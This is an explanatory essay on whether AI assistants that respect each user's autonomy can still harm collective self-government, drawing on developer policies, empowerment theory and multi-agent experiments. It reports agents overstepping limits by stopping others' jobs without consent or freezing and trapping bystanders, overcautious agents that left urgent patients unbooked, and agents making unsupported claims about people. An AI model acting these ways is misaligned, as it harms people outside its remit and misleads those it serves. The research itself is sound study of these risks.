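# Can AI assistants that respect each user's autonomy still weaken collective self-government?

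## What assistants promise each user, and what collective self-government requires

AI assistants are programs, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, that answer questions, draft documents and increasingly carry out tasks for their users. Developers and researchers usually judge an assistant's effect on human autonomy by how it treats the individual user, such as whether it tells them the truth and leaves the decision to them. Collective self-government is a group's ability to form judgments, make decisions that take effect, and revise them later. A group might conceivably lose that ability even if every member has an assistant that fully respects their autonomy.

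In a hypothetical town of 12,000 adults, residents will vote on whether to sell a town-owned wood to a developer who wants to build houses there. Nearly all of them ask an assistant about the sale first, and many use one to write to the council. The assistants report the known facts, explain the case for and against, recommend a vote only to residents who want a recommendation, and draft a letter only after the resident has decided what it should argue. After the vote, nobody can point to a conversation in which an assistant misled or pushed them.

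The town could still be harmed in other ways. The drainage survey might contain a mistake that every assistant repeats in good faith, leading thousands of people to make the same error. The planning clerk, who used to get sixty letters about a proposal like this, might get four thousand, all sincere and fluent, and stop reading them. The developer might have a much better negotiating agent than the council has. No assistant wrongs its own user in any of these cases. It is unclear whether such problems would remain ordinary nuisances, of the sort towns have always managed to get through, or could add up to a lasting loss of the town's control over its own affairs.

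Current use is quite different from this scenario. Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations with Claude from a single week for *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01% of American conversations the user asked whom or what to vote for. At those rates, a resident who had 500 conversations a year would bring up elections two or three times annually and ask for a voting recommendation once in twenty years. Anthropic expected the share of election questions to rise as polling day approached. It also found that people more often asked for information to help them reach their own conclusion, such as where a candidate stands on an issue. So if assistants shape the vote on the wood, they will probably do so more through the facts they supply than through advice on how to vote.

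### The published promises

A per-user guarantee is an assurance about how an assistant treats its own user, such as not manipulating them and leaving decisions to them. OpenAI's version is in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values in October 2026, as announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the five is human agency, by which OpenAI means that a model should strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In February 2025, OpenAI already wanted its models to help users make their own best decisions and to avoid steering them with an agenda.

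The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage from the new text that makes the promise more exact. If a model decides for itself what a person truly wants, or "what future society should choose", it replaces their judgment with its own, which OpenAI counts as a loss of human agency. OpenAI's example is a user about to send an angry email. The model may point out that the user could regret it and help them think it over, but it should not treat its forecast of their regret as a decision they have already made. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully meet these aims.

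Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses in training and treats as the final authority on what it intends Claude to be. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic wants Claude to respect users' right to make decisions within their own life and purview, offer balanced perspectives, and encourage people to think independently instead of relying on Claude.

Besides their promises to each user, both companies make promises about society. In the Model Spec of October 2025, OpenAI (2025) drew "red lines" against the use of its models for manipulation at scale, for undermining human autonomy, or for eroding participation in civic processes, and Mowshowitz found the red lines unchanged a year later. Anthropic pays more attention to how harm might come about without anyone intending it. It observes in its constitution that Claude talks with so many people at once that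 nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society. It also observes that all copies of a model share the same weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour), so their choices correlate and consistent mistakes compound. Among the harms Anthropic wants Claude to avoid is damage to the structures that support collective discourse, decision-making and self-government.

The red lines would stop a developer from using a model to flood residents with propaganda, but nobody in the town with the wood does that. Anthropic's remark about correlated choices is more relevant, since it describes the faulty drainage survey fairly well. But Claude has to weigh that consideration within a conversation, where it cannot see how many other residents have just received the same answer or how many letters the clerk already has.

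One change in OpenAI's 2026 text concerns bystanders, the people an assistant affects while working for someone else. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI moved the principle on controlling and communicating side effects from the "root" level, which users cannot override, to the "user" level, which they can. He regrets the move but adds that, according to the answer he got from Anthropic's Opus model, it made no functional difference given the instructions users could already give.

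OpenAI has a reason for concentrating on the user. In March 2026 it explained that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. It argued that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey according to its view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions on a very broad scale. This serious argument also applies to the town. An assistant that quietly wrote weaker letters for one side, because it had concluded that the council was overloaded or that the wood ought to stand, would itself be interfering with the vote. The gap in the promises is therefore partly deliberate, and it leaves the protection of the group to somebody else. OpenAI had already acknowledged in the 2025 Spec that model behaviour alone cannot mitigate every risk from AI.

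### Measuring autonomy one conversation at a time

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, made the first large-scale attempt to measure how real conversations with an assistant affect people's autonomy. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, using a tool that summarises patterns without showing researchers anyone's chats. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are inauthentic, or their actions do not fit their values. Because a transcript seldom reveals whether any of this has happened, they rated the potential for each of the three.

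Their illustration is close to the town's vote: someone is deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest.

- **Reality distortion potential.** The assistant might lead the person to believe that the site is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there.
- **Value judgment distortion potential.** The person might come away holding that economic needs override environmental protection, having yielded to a pressure they did not notice.
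- **Action distortion potential.** Short of time, the person might have the assistant write their public comment, and the comment might fail to express their position.

After a filter removed purely technical chats, another Claude model, Opus 4.5, rated the remaining conversations from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion potential. The team checked these ratings against human labels. Anthropic reports severe reality distortion potential in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations, severe value judgment distortion potential in 1 in 2,100, and severe action distortion potential in 1 in 6,000. Mild cases were more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each kind.

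Disempowerment potential varied considerably by topic, appearing in about 9.5% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, 6.2% of those on society and culture, 3% of those on law and government, and almost none on software. Society and culture had the highest rate of "actualized" disempowerment, about 0.65%, meaning that the text held reasonable evidence that the user had acted on the distortion. Conversations on civic subjects therefore carry this risk too, even if few people ask how to vote.

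The trend and the ratings come from a different sample, conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In that sample, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why. The models may have changed, or the people who leave feedback, or users' willingness to bring up vulnerable subjects. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds received thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Approval fell below the baseline when users appeared to have acted on a distorted value judgment or sent words that were not really theirs, but people who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations favourably. A developer that relied on user satisfaction to show that its per-user guarantee holds would therefore miss many failures, especially those involving false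 beliefs.

In most of these conversations, users freely asked what they should do, or asked for a script, and accepted the answer with little pushback. Anthropic describes this as people voluntarily giving up their judgment while Claude obliges. This is awkward for the per-user guarantee even on its own terms, because leaving the choice to the user does not settle what an assistant should do when the user wants it to choose.

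The study covers one company's consumer product and relies on automated ratings of subjective matters. The more important limit for the town is that privacy rules confined Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts. They also say explicitly that a person can see clearly, judge authentically and act on their values while the world around them stays at odds with those values. If all 12,000 residents had conversations that scored "none" on every kind, the scores would be the same whether the clerk read the letters or threw them away. Sharma and colleagues distinguish their subject from the more permanent and structural loss that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues fear in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) as AI displaces people from the economy, culture and the state.

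### Three capacities of a group

*On Democracy* (1998), by the American political scientist Robert Dahl, lists criteria that a democratic process must meet, and these cover much of what one would measure at the level of the town. For forming judgments, the criterion is "enlightened understanding", which requires that members have equal and effective opportunities to learn about the alternatives and their likely consequences. For revising decisions, it is control of the agenda, under which members choose what comes up for decision and can always reopen what they decided earlier. *Size and Democracy* (1973), by Dahl and Edward Tufte, is a better source on making decisions that take effect. It separates citizens' control over what their polity decides from the polity's capacity to respond to what its citizens want. A small town can score well on control and badly on capacity if, for example,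 its citizens control the vote on preventing floods but the town has no power over the river upstream.

Dahl also requires equal votes and the inclusion of nearly all adults, and the three capacities make little sense without similar requirements. If five councillors judge, decide and revise on everyone's behalf and nobody can remove them, only the councillors have those capacities, not the town as a whole.

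Collective disempowerment is a lasting loss of collective self-government, whether or not any individual feels less free. The word "lasting" distinguishes this loss from a mistake that can be corrected. A town that sells its woodland on bad information still governs itself if it can discover the mistake, argue about it and change course, for example by buying land back or planting elsewhere.

Self-government is also different from welfare, meaning how well the members fare in total. Suppose a village of 100 households votes, after open debate, for a festival that costs each household £50 and gives each one enjoyment worth £30, leaving the village £2,000 worse off. The next spring, the residents look at the accounts and vote to drop it. Welfare fell, but all three capacities worked. A second village hands its budget to a management company under a fifty-year contract with no way out. The company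 saves each household £200 a year, but when 80 of the 100 households vote to reopen the library, nothing happens. This village is richer but no longer governs itself in anything the budget affects.

Experiments with groups of AI agents mostly report a figure like the £2,000, either a total payoff or a score on a shared task. A bad figure is direct evidence of a poor outcome, but it is evidence of lost control only if there is also evidence that the group could not notice the result or could not act on it.

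### How two good choices make a bad result

Two ideas from economics explain how poor outcomes can arise even when every assistant serves its user well. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the choice. A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice.

Ana and Ben both want the planning clerk to study their views on the wood. The clerk has ten hours. Ana and Ben can each send one page or have an assistant prepare forty. The clerk must spend two hours sorting each forty-page submission before she can study anything, but she then spends more of the remaining time on it than on a one-page one. The table shows how many hours she spends studying each person's views.

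| | Ben sends one page | Ben sends forty pages |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana sends one page** | Ana 5, Ben 5 | Ana 2, Ben 6 |
| **Ana sends forty pages** | Ana 6, Ben 2 | Ana 3, Ben 3 |

Suppose Ana and Ben each start by sending one page. If Ana switches to forty, she gains an hour of attention and Ben loses three, which is the externality. (Externalities can also be positive. If Ana's forty pages exposed an error in the drainage survey, Ben would benefit without doing any work.) Ben now does better by switching too, because he would get three hours instead of two. Once both send forty pages, neither can gain by going back alone, so this is the equilibrium. Together they get six hours of attention, down from ten when each sent one page.

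Ana's assistant can truthfully tell her that a forty-page document will serve her better whatever Ben does, mention that sending it will leave Ben worse off, and leave the decision to her. Ben's assistant can do the same for him. Both per-user guarantees hold, yet when Ana and Ben each send the longer document, both end up worse off than if neither had.

Ana and Ben still have the power to govern themselves. They can ask the council for a one-page limit, and if the council adopts and enforces it, they each get their five hours back. Their position is more serious if the request has to go through the same clerk, in the same pile.

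## How help for one user can take options away from others

When Ana sends forty pages, Ben loses three hours of the clerk's attention. Hours are easy to count, but many losses to bystanders have no obvious unit of measurement. Suppose the council also holds sessions about the wood on four evenings, with one place left at each. Ana has not decided which evening suits her, so her assistant reserves all four places, tells her, and lets her choose. The assistant has kept every promise to Ana, but Ben can no longer attend the session he wanted to go to.

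Comparing Ana's gain with Ben's loss takes a measure of how much each of them can influence what happens next.

### Counting options in bits

Empowerment measures how prepared a person is, regardless of what they want to do. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce it with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared.

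Formally, empowerment is the mutual information between a person's actions and later states of the world. Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Imagine an observer trying to predict which session Ben will attend. The more it helps the observer to learn what Ben asked for, the more Ben's request influences the result. In symbols,

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

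where A is the action, S is the later state, H(S) is the observer's uncertainty about the state beforehand, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the action. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Four equally likely outcomes carry two bits.

Suppose Ben's only possible actions are to ask for one of the four evenings, and he is equally likely to ask for any of them. Before Ana's assistant makes its reservations, each request leads to a different outcome, so H(S) is two bits, H(S | A) is zero and Ben's empowerment is two bits. Afterwards he can still make all four requests, but each gets the same reply, that the session is full. The observer is now certain of the outcome, so Ben's empowerment is zero, the lowest possible value.

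The result depends on how we assume people act. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes potential empowerment, the most influence a person could have from a given position, from effective empowerment, the influence that a particular way of acting has. If each action has only one possible result, potential empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states, which for Ben's four evenings again gives two bits. But if Ben would always have asked for Tuesday, his effective empowerment was zero, because an observer learns nothing from a request that was certain in advance. Losing Tuesday would not change that figure, even though it was the only evening he wanted.

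Assuming that people choose their actions at random can mislead too. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If the agent picks uniformly among them, the mutual information between its actions and their effects is only about 0.08 bits. If it takes the one different action half the time, the mutual information is one bit, which correctly reflects a choice between two effects. A person with many equivalent ways to stay in a room and one way to leave could therefore lose the exit with hardly any change in a measure that assumes uniformly random choice.

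Some researchers want assistants to maximise their user's empowerment, which is about the most literal way to widen what the user can do. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use one person's effective empowerment as the objective, so the assistant doesn't have to work out what that person wants. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) also focuses on one person's empowerment, and applies the idea to language models that help people write code. The assistant uses the model's uncertainty to find the next important decision and helps the programmer reach it.

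Even for that person, more bits of empowerment are not always better. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a case in which someone has four possible goals and three moves. One assistant blocks all the goals but lets the person flip any of seven irrelevant switches. With eight choices per move, including flipping nothing, there are 512 possible histories, or nine bits. Another assistant locks the switches and lets the person reach any of the goals, which allows just 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would block the goals and leave the switches free. So a fall in a bystander's empowerment is a warning that they may have lost something, but one still has to find out what they lost.

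### A loss compared with another assistant

Blaming an assistant for every option a bystander lacks would make little sense, so Disempower-Grid, a suite of small simulated worlds, defines bystander disempowerment relative to a reference assistant. It takes the empowerment the bystander can expect over time with the reference assistant and subtracts what the bystander can expect with the assistant under test. If the difference is positive, the tested assistant has disempowered the bystander. Ben loses two bits if the reference assistant would have reserved nothing, but he loses nothing if it would also have reserved all four evenings.

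They also prove a theorem about when this happens. Call an action a tradeoff if it raises the user's expected empowerment and lowers the bystander's, each by at least some fixed amount. The theorem needs three quantities:

- η, how many more tradeoff actions the assistant takes than the reference assistant does, on average;
- δ, the least that each of these actions costs the bystander, including its effects on later moments;
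- ε, the most that the bystander could gain from all the other differences between the two assistants.

The assistant disempowers the bystander if η × δ is greater than ε. Suppose it takes three extra tradeoff actions (η = 3), each reducing the bystander's empowerment by at least half a bit (δ = 0.5), while its other behaviour increases that empowerment by at most one bit (ε = 1). The bystander loses at least 1.5 bits and gains at most one, for a net loss of at least half a bit.

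The proof is little more than this subtraction. The user's gain does not appear in the inequality, but it explains why an assistant that maximises the user's empowerment would keep choosing such actions. The assistant has a reason to take them whenever they come up and no reason to avoid them. The theorem does not establish how often they come up.

An assistant can take options away from others at a bottleneck, such as a corridor. If it closes the corridor, the bystander can reach only some of the locations they could reach before. If closing it also gives the user more room, it is a tradeoff action, and an assistant that does this often enough will meet the theorem's condition. Ana's reservations had a similar effect, because the four remaining places were a bottleneck for everyone who still wanted to attend.

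### What happened in the simulated worlds

In Disempower-Grid, a user and a bystander move around a grid with walls and boxes, each heading for a goal. Neither one's reward depends on the other's. The user starts confined by boxes, and an assistant learns by trial and error how to help the user.

In one hand-built layout with a narrow hallway, the assistant frees the user by pushing a box aside, but this also traps the bystander in the hallway, and the assistant leaves the box there. It could have helped the user just as much without trapping the bystander by stepping out of the way, but it had no reason to prefer that option.

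Assistants with fewer abilities were not reliably safer. In another layout, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the user less than one that could do both, yet it disempowered the bystander to a similar degree. In a third, an assistant without a body could move any box on the grid, and in a fourth it could also freeze the bystander for four time steps. It got no reward for freezing the bystander, but it learned to do so from the objective of empowering the user, and did it more often as training went on.

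The larger experiment used 400 randomly generated layouts, four levels of capability and two objectives. The assistant either maximised the user's empowerment or worked out where the user was heading and helped them get there, which is called goal inference. It disempowered the bystander in between 27% and 96% of layouts, depending on the capability level and objective.

Letting the assistant freeze the bystander raised the rate under goal inference but not under empowerment maximisation. A plausible explanation is that an assistant helping the user reach one destination has little reason to affect the bystander once the user's path is clear, unless it can easily stop the bystander from getting in the way. An assistant that maximises empowerment is already moving boxes to open up as much space as possible for the user. In many layouts this probably takes options away from the bystander anyway,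 so freezing would deepen the loss without increasing the number of layouts where it occurs.

These percentages do not estimate how often real assistants disempower people. The grids measured five cells by five, and the generator looked for positions where boxes could trap the user, so the assistant always had something to move. There was only one assistant, and the user and bystander followed fixed route-planning programs, whereas real people could complain, bargain or ask the assistant to put the box back. The assistant was compared with one that acted at random, which is a convenient baseline but an odd standard of conduct. Random moves can block a bystander as well as free one, so a comparison with an assistant that did nothing, or one that took ordinary care, might give a higher or lower rate. The experiment does show that an assistant can take options away from a bystander without any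 hostile instruction, even when the user's and bystander's goals do not conflict.

*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants that were built around one user but came to involve other people. It identified 118 cases of risk, 94 of them supported by a study's own empirical evidence. Some of the people involved never used the assistant. For example, note-taking assistants recorded others in a meeting, and assistants with access to a user's mailbox handled information about that user's friends and colleagues. Models also leaked more private information in group conversations than in comparable conversations with one person.

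Leaking a person's information is a different kind of harm from blocking a hallway, but it can also take options away. If a buyer's highest acceptable price leaks to the seller, the buyer may no longer be able to get a lower one. The review shows that assistants for one person regularly reach others, but it gives no real-world figures comparable to the 27% or the 96%.

### Giving the bystander a weight

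An obvious remedy is joint empowerment, in which the assistant maximises the sum of the user's empowerment and the bystander's. The Disempower-Grid study tested this on 110 variations of the hallway layout, in 106 of which the ordinary empowerment-maximising assistant had disempowered the bystander. In 52% of those 106, the assistant with the joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment. In the other 48% it had no significant effect on the bystander's empowerment, which is still better than reducing it.

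With the joint objective, the user's reward across the 106 layouts was significantly lower than with the ordinary assistant, while the bystander's was significantly higher. Someone choosing an assistant for themselves might therefore reasonably prefer the ordinary one. The joint objective also requires the assistant to know what each bystander can do, which is difficult in a room full of strangers.

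A plain sum may also not be the right objective. Suppose an assistant can raise its user from three bits to five by reducing a bystander from two bits to zero. The total is five bits either way, so an assistant maximizing the sum has no reason to spare the bystander. One could weight the bystander's bits two or ten times as heavily, but the experiment doesn't show which weight is fair.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, approach this as a problem of fair division. Their measure of a person's power is based on the goals the person could attain, which avoids the trouble with irrelevant switches. If someone can choose with certainty among k goals, their power is the logarithm of k, the same figure as in the simple case of Ben's evenings. To combine people's power, Heitzig and Potham start from requirements such as treating everyone alike and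 preferring a transfer from a more powerful person to a less powerful one. These lead to the formula

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where I is each person's power in bits, the sum runs over everyone, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) sets how strongly the formula protects people with little power. With ξ at 1, the position with three bits and two bits scores about 1.4, while the one with five and zero scores just below zero. The assistant would leave the bystander alone.

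The formula protects a person's last bit of choice especially well. If everyone starts with one bit, one person's fall to zero outweighs any gain to k other people, as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. When ξ is 2, this protects one person against three others. To protect each resident of the town against the other 11,999, ξ would have to be almost 14. One resident's loss of their last choice would then outweigh any benefit to all the rest, which many people would find excessive. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their requirements may seem extreme, and defend them by appealing to minimal individual rights. The requirements determine the shape of the formula but leave the value of ξ for someone to choose.

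Their objective could also conflict with the per-user guarantee. Heitzig and Potham point out that an assistant might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate and so increased their power overall. For example, a resident who wrongly believed that everyone else had kept their submission to one page might do the same, leaving the clerk more time for all of them. Unlike Ana's first assistant, which was honest with her but took no account of Ben, an assistant that followed this objective would consider Ben but might have reason to deceive them both.

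### When the bystanders have assistants too

Disempower-Grid has only one assistant, so any conclusion about a town where everyone has an assistant is an inference. In such a town, Ben would be a bystander to Ana's assistant and the user of his own. His assistant might undo the harm hers does, or the two assistants might make things worse for both Ana and Ben.

If the affected person also has an assistant, most of the harm should be undone where it is reversible and the first user does not need it. The second assistant has a reason to restore that person's options, which the first assistant lacked. In the hallway, the bystander's assistant could pull the box back, since the user would be just as well off without the blockage. Ben's assistant could likewise ask Ana's to release the evenings she does not want. Ana would have to decide a little earlier, and Ben would get most of his options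 back.

If assistants can only push boxes, Ben's assistant cannot help him once a box is stuck against a wall, and its attempts to make room might jam something else. Freezing is worse because two assistants can freeze each other's users at the same moment. Neither user can then move, even though each assistant was trying to give its own user more freedom.

The number of assistants that affect each person also matters. Suppose Ben's own assistant gives him two bits of empowerment, and every other assistant that affects him takes away a tenth of a bit. With ten of these he is still one bit better off than if nobody had an assistant, with twenty he breaks even, and with more he is worse off. The losses cannot keep adding up like this, because empowerment never falls below zero, but the example shows why it matters how widely each assistant's effects spread. The number that affect Ben may stay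 at ten however large the town becomes if assistants affect only their users' near neighbours, but it could be 11,999 if they all act on the same council.

Other people's assistants can also reduce Ben's empowerment without removing any of his options. Suppose many assistants constantly make and cancel reservations, so that half the time Ben gets the evening he asks for, and otherwise he gets one drawn at random from all four. Every evening is still possible, and he gets his choice 62.5% of the time. But his empowerment has fallen from two bits to about 0.45, because the evening he gets now depends much less on the one he requests.

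Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) modelled this kind of interference in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*. Each agent tries to maximise its own empowerment and treats everyone else's actions as noise. In one experiment, an elastic tendon joined two pendulums, each controlled by one agent. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to hold its own pendulum upright and restrict the other's movement. When the two were similarly strong, both could get their pendulums upright, though each generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent would have. This suggests that giving everyone an assistant would help most if the assistants were about equally capable.

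Shah and colleagues also simulated a flock of 125 agents. Under the usual rules of such models, agents turn to match their neighbours until the whole flock flies the same way, and their average empowerment falls. When every agent maximised its own empowerment instead, the average stayed much higher, but the flock split into two streams flying in opposite directions. The influence between agents was about 700 times weaker in the second-nearest distance band than in the nearest, so the simulation models local effects and provides little evidence about thousands of people dealing with one council.

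Neither flock governed itself, because self-government requires a procedure through which individual choices can produce a common decision and later revise it, and neither flock had one. The members of the flock that flew together had a common direction but little ability to change it. In the other flock, each member could change course, but the members had no way of choosing a course together.

Individual empowerment is a poor measure of such a procedure, as the vote on the wood shows. Suppose each of the other 11,999 adults votes by tossing a coin. Ben's vote then changes the result about 0.7% of the time, which gives him roughly 0.00004 bits of empowerment over the wood. All the residents together have one full bit, because their votes fully determine the result. Heitzig and Potham mention that a group's power could be measured directly, by the goals its members can attain together, but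 their formula adds up individuals, as does joint empowerment. If the council abolished the vote, the individual losses would total less than half a bit for the whole town. An assistant that maximised the sum of everyone's empowerment would accept that loss to give one resident a choice of two drop-in evenings instead of one.

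## Separate assistants drawing on a shared resource

Ana's and Ben's assistants get in each other's way because both need the clerk's time. Assistants for different people will often conflict like this over a shared budget, a calendar or a row of charging points. Economists call these common-pool resources, meaning that it is hard to keep people from using them and that whatever one person takes is unavailable to others.

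Suppose four households share a pond that holds at most 100 trout. The fish left at the end of one season double in number by the start of the next, up to that limit, so the households can take 50 a year between them indefinitely. But if a household leaves one more fish in the water, that fish becomes two, and the household can expect to catch only a quarter of those, or half a fish. It does better to catch the fish now. If all four households reason this way, they empty the pond in the first year and get 25 trout each. If they had kept to 50 a year, each would have caught 12.5 a year and had more in total by the third year.

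An assistant could explain all this truthfully to its household, which could still decide to fish. But shared resources are not always depleted like the pond. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented communities that preserved theirs by monitoring one another's use and punishing overuse, lightly at first. Separate assistants might make such arrangements easier to reach because they can exchange messages at any hour, or they might each serve only their own user and reach none.

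### One agent for everyone, or one each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared three ways of serving several people who share a resource: a coordinator, which is a single agent serving everyone; a silent team, in which each person has a separate agent and the agents cannot communicate; and a peer-to-peer team, in which the separate agents can message one another. The comparison covered 77 scenarios in four environments, with up to five models: Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, two versions of GPT-5.6 (sol and terra) and Qwen3.8-max. The resource was always too scarce to satisfy everyone separately, but sensible compromises were possible.

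In the first environment, the shared resource was a budget of tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. Between 4 and 16 researchers each left an agent to run a queue of overnight jobs. In one scenario, four researchers had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens, but a budget of only 100 million. One researcher needed results for an executive review on Monday, while another was willing to wait until Friday. Paliskara and colleagues scored each run by the value of the finished work, as a percentage of the best achievable. With Opus 5, the coordinator reached 64%, the peer-to-peer team 30% and the silent team 7%. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 32%, 12% and 2%.

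As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted on a job fell from 66% to 10%, and the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents fell from 82% to 25%. Inaction wasted work because every job started automatically. If 100 hours of work are spread evenly over four jobs that need 50 hours each, none gets finished, but stopping two at the start would let the other two finish. The amount of work that went into unfinished jobs was the factor most closely associated with large teams' low scores.

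Some agents overstepped by stopping or shrinking other people's jobs without consent. GPT and Qwen agents did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A team can therefore raise its total score by letting one person's agent overrule another person, which is a good reason not to treat that score as a measure of self-government.

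In the second environment, four programmers each wanted a fix added to the same software before a release deadline, and their agents had to share one or two test machines. The teams delivered 81% of the best achievable value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, while the coordinators delivered 92% and 93%. Coordinators almost always put the more valuable of two fixes first, but teams did so for only 19% to 49% of pairs, which is no better than chance.

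The clinic environment tested whether agents could pool information. Urgent patients called a fully booked clinic, and to see one of them in time an agent had to move a routine appointment and rebook the displaced patient. In some scenarios each patient gave all the important facts in one call, while in others the facts were scattered across calls. For example, a man on the blood thinner warfarin calls only to move next week's test. His daughter, calling another agent about her inhaler, mentions that a dentist has just put him on an antibiotic, which means he needs the test today. The table shows the percentage of urgent patients each arrangement booked in time while also rebooking the displaced patient.

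| Model | Facts together: team | Facts together: coordinator | Facts scattered: team | Facts scattered: coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.1 | 83.3 | 70.2 | 84.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2 | 88.7 | 44.8 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 92.8 | 96.8 | 56.9 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.6 | 89.9 | 44.9 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 82.5 | 92.1 | 67.9 | 76.3 |

For three of the models, most of the gap appears only when the facts are scattered. The agents' failure to share information explains only part of this. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams missed a patient in the scattered scenarios, some agent had every relevant fact by the end of the run. The agents often knew enough to book but did not, and many offered a later date rather than disturb a routine appointment.

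Letting agents message each other did not reliably help either. At the clinic, silent teams matched or beat peer-to-peer teams for every model except GPT-5.6-terra. With Opus 5, silent teams scored 81.0%, compared with 69.5% for peer-to-peer teams. Silent agents could still read and write notes on patients' records, so information reached the others without messages. Messaging may also have taken time that agents could have used for booking.

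In the last environment, groups of up to 16 people delegated a shared food order or a trip, and one person had a particular request. In one scenario, a man with coeliac disease had asked the group not to spend its budget on an expensive gluten-free main course for him, because two side dishes would do. The coordinator honoured such requests in 88% of runs with Opus 5 and 75% with Sonnet 5. Peer-to-peer teams did so in 44% and 37%, and silent teams rarely did.

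Timing was a large part of the problem here. In 94% to 99% of completed runs across the four models tested, the request had been sent to the agent that placed the order. But it was in that agent's context (the text the model can take into account when it acts) in only 47% to 67% of runs. In the others, the agent confirmed the order before the message reached it. The order met the request 56% to 68% of the time when the request was in context, and 19% to 36% of the time when it was not.

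Agents also made at least one change that went against the request in 65% to 77% of team runs, and Claude agents made unsupported claims about people in more than half of theirs. Paliskara and colleagues do not show that either behaviour lowered the scores, and Opus 5 judged which claims were unsupported, including those in its own runs. Still, not all of these assistants behaved well. An assistant can keep its promises to its own user while deleting someone else's dinner plans, and a guarantee that also covered other people's stated requests would rule out some of this behaviour.

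### What closed the gap

Different remedies worked in each environment. For the token budget, the remedy was to add a team lead, an agent with no jobs of its own that decided how to divide the budget, while every researcher kept a separate agent. Teams with each version of the lead outperformed the leaderless team at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. With an added instruction to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator, but teams of sixteen did not.

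In the software environment, a lead alone did little because the agents still did not know which fixes mattered most. Once everyone had the release manager's priority order and the lead dropped the last fix straight away, the teams reached 97% with either model, slightly above the coordinator. This was a small test, with five runs per scenario. Opus 5 agents did about as well with the priority order but no lead. Sonnet 5 agents needed a further instruction to drop the last fix, and the same instruction made Opus 5 teams worse.

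At the clinic, giving every agent three instructions raised success more than using a coordinator did. Agents had to offer urgent patients nothing other than a same-day visit, act on information about a patient even if it came from someone else, and book before ending the call. With Opus 5, success rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% with a coordinator. With Sonnet 5, it rose from 65.3% to 91.8%, compared with 74.2% with a coordinator.

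Instructions helped less with group orders. House rules against changing other people's items or checking out early raised the share of honoured requests to 58% with Opus 5 and 61% with Sonnet 5, still far below the share with the coordinator. Letting only a lead check out made no difference. Having the ordering system refuse to place an order while the agent had unread messages did help. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 runs with this safeguard, the agents honoured the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% when the runs were repeated unchanged. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62% and 30%.

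The coordinators did not get the extra instructions, so the results don't show that instructed teams are better than coordinators. On the token budget, for example, the coordinator had only a general request to do its best for everyone, while the lead knew that equal shares were not the aim. The original comparison was also uneven, because the coordinator started with everyone's requests in one place and authority over all of them, while each team had to assemble that knowledge and authority. Paliskara and colleagues also screened the clinic scenarios to make sure that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could do well on them. The experiments show that separate assistants can waste a shared resource badly and that fairly simple rules often prevent it, but they don't show how large the loss typically is.

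The results also don't show a group losing control of its affairs. Most of the users were away while the agents worked, so nobody had the chance to look at what had happened and change the rules. A research group that found its budget wasted could appoint a lead agent the next day. It would then have to accept that a lead ranking jobs by value will sometimes give a person nothing. Whether people would accept that from an agent is a political question that scores can't settle.

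### Resources that renew

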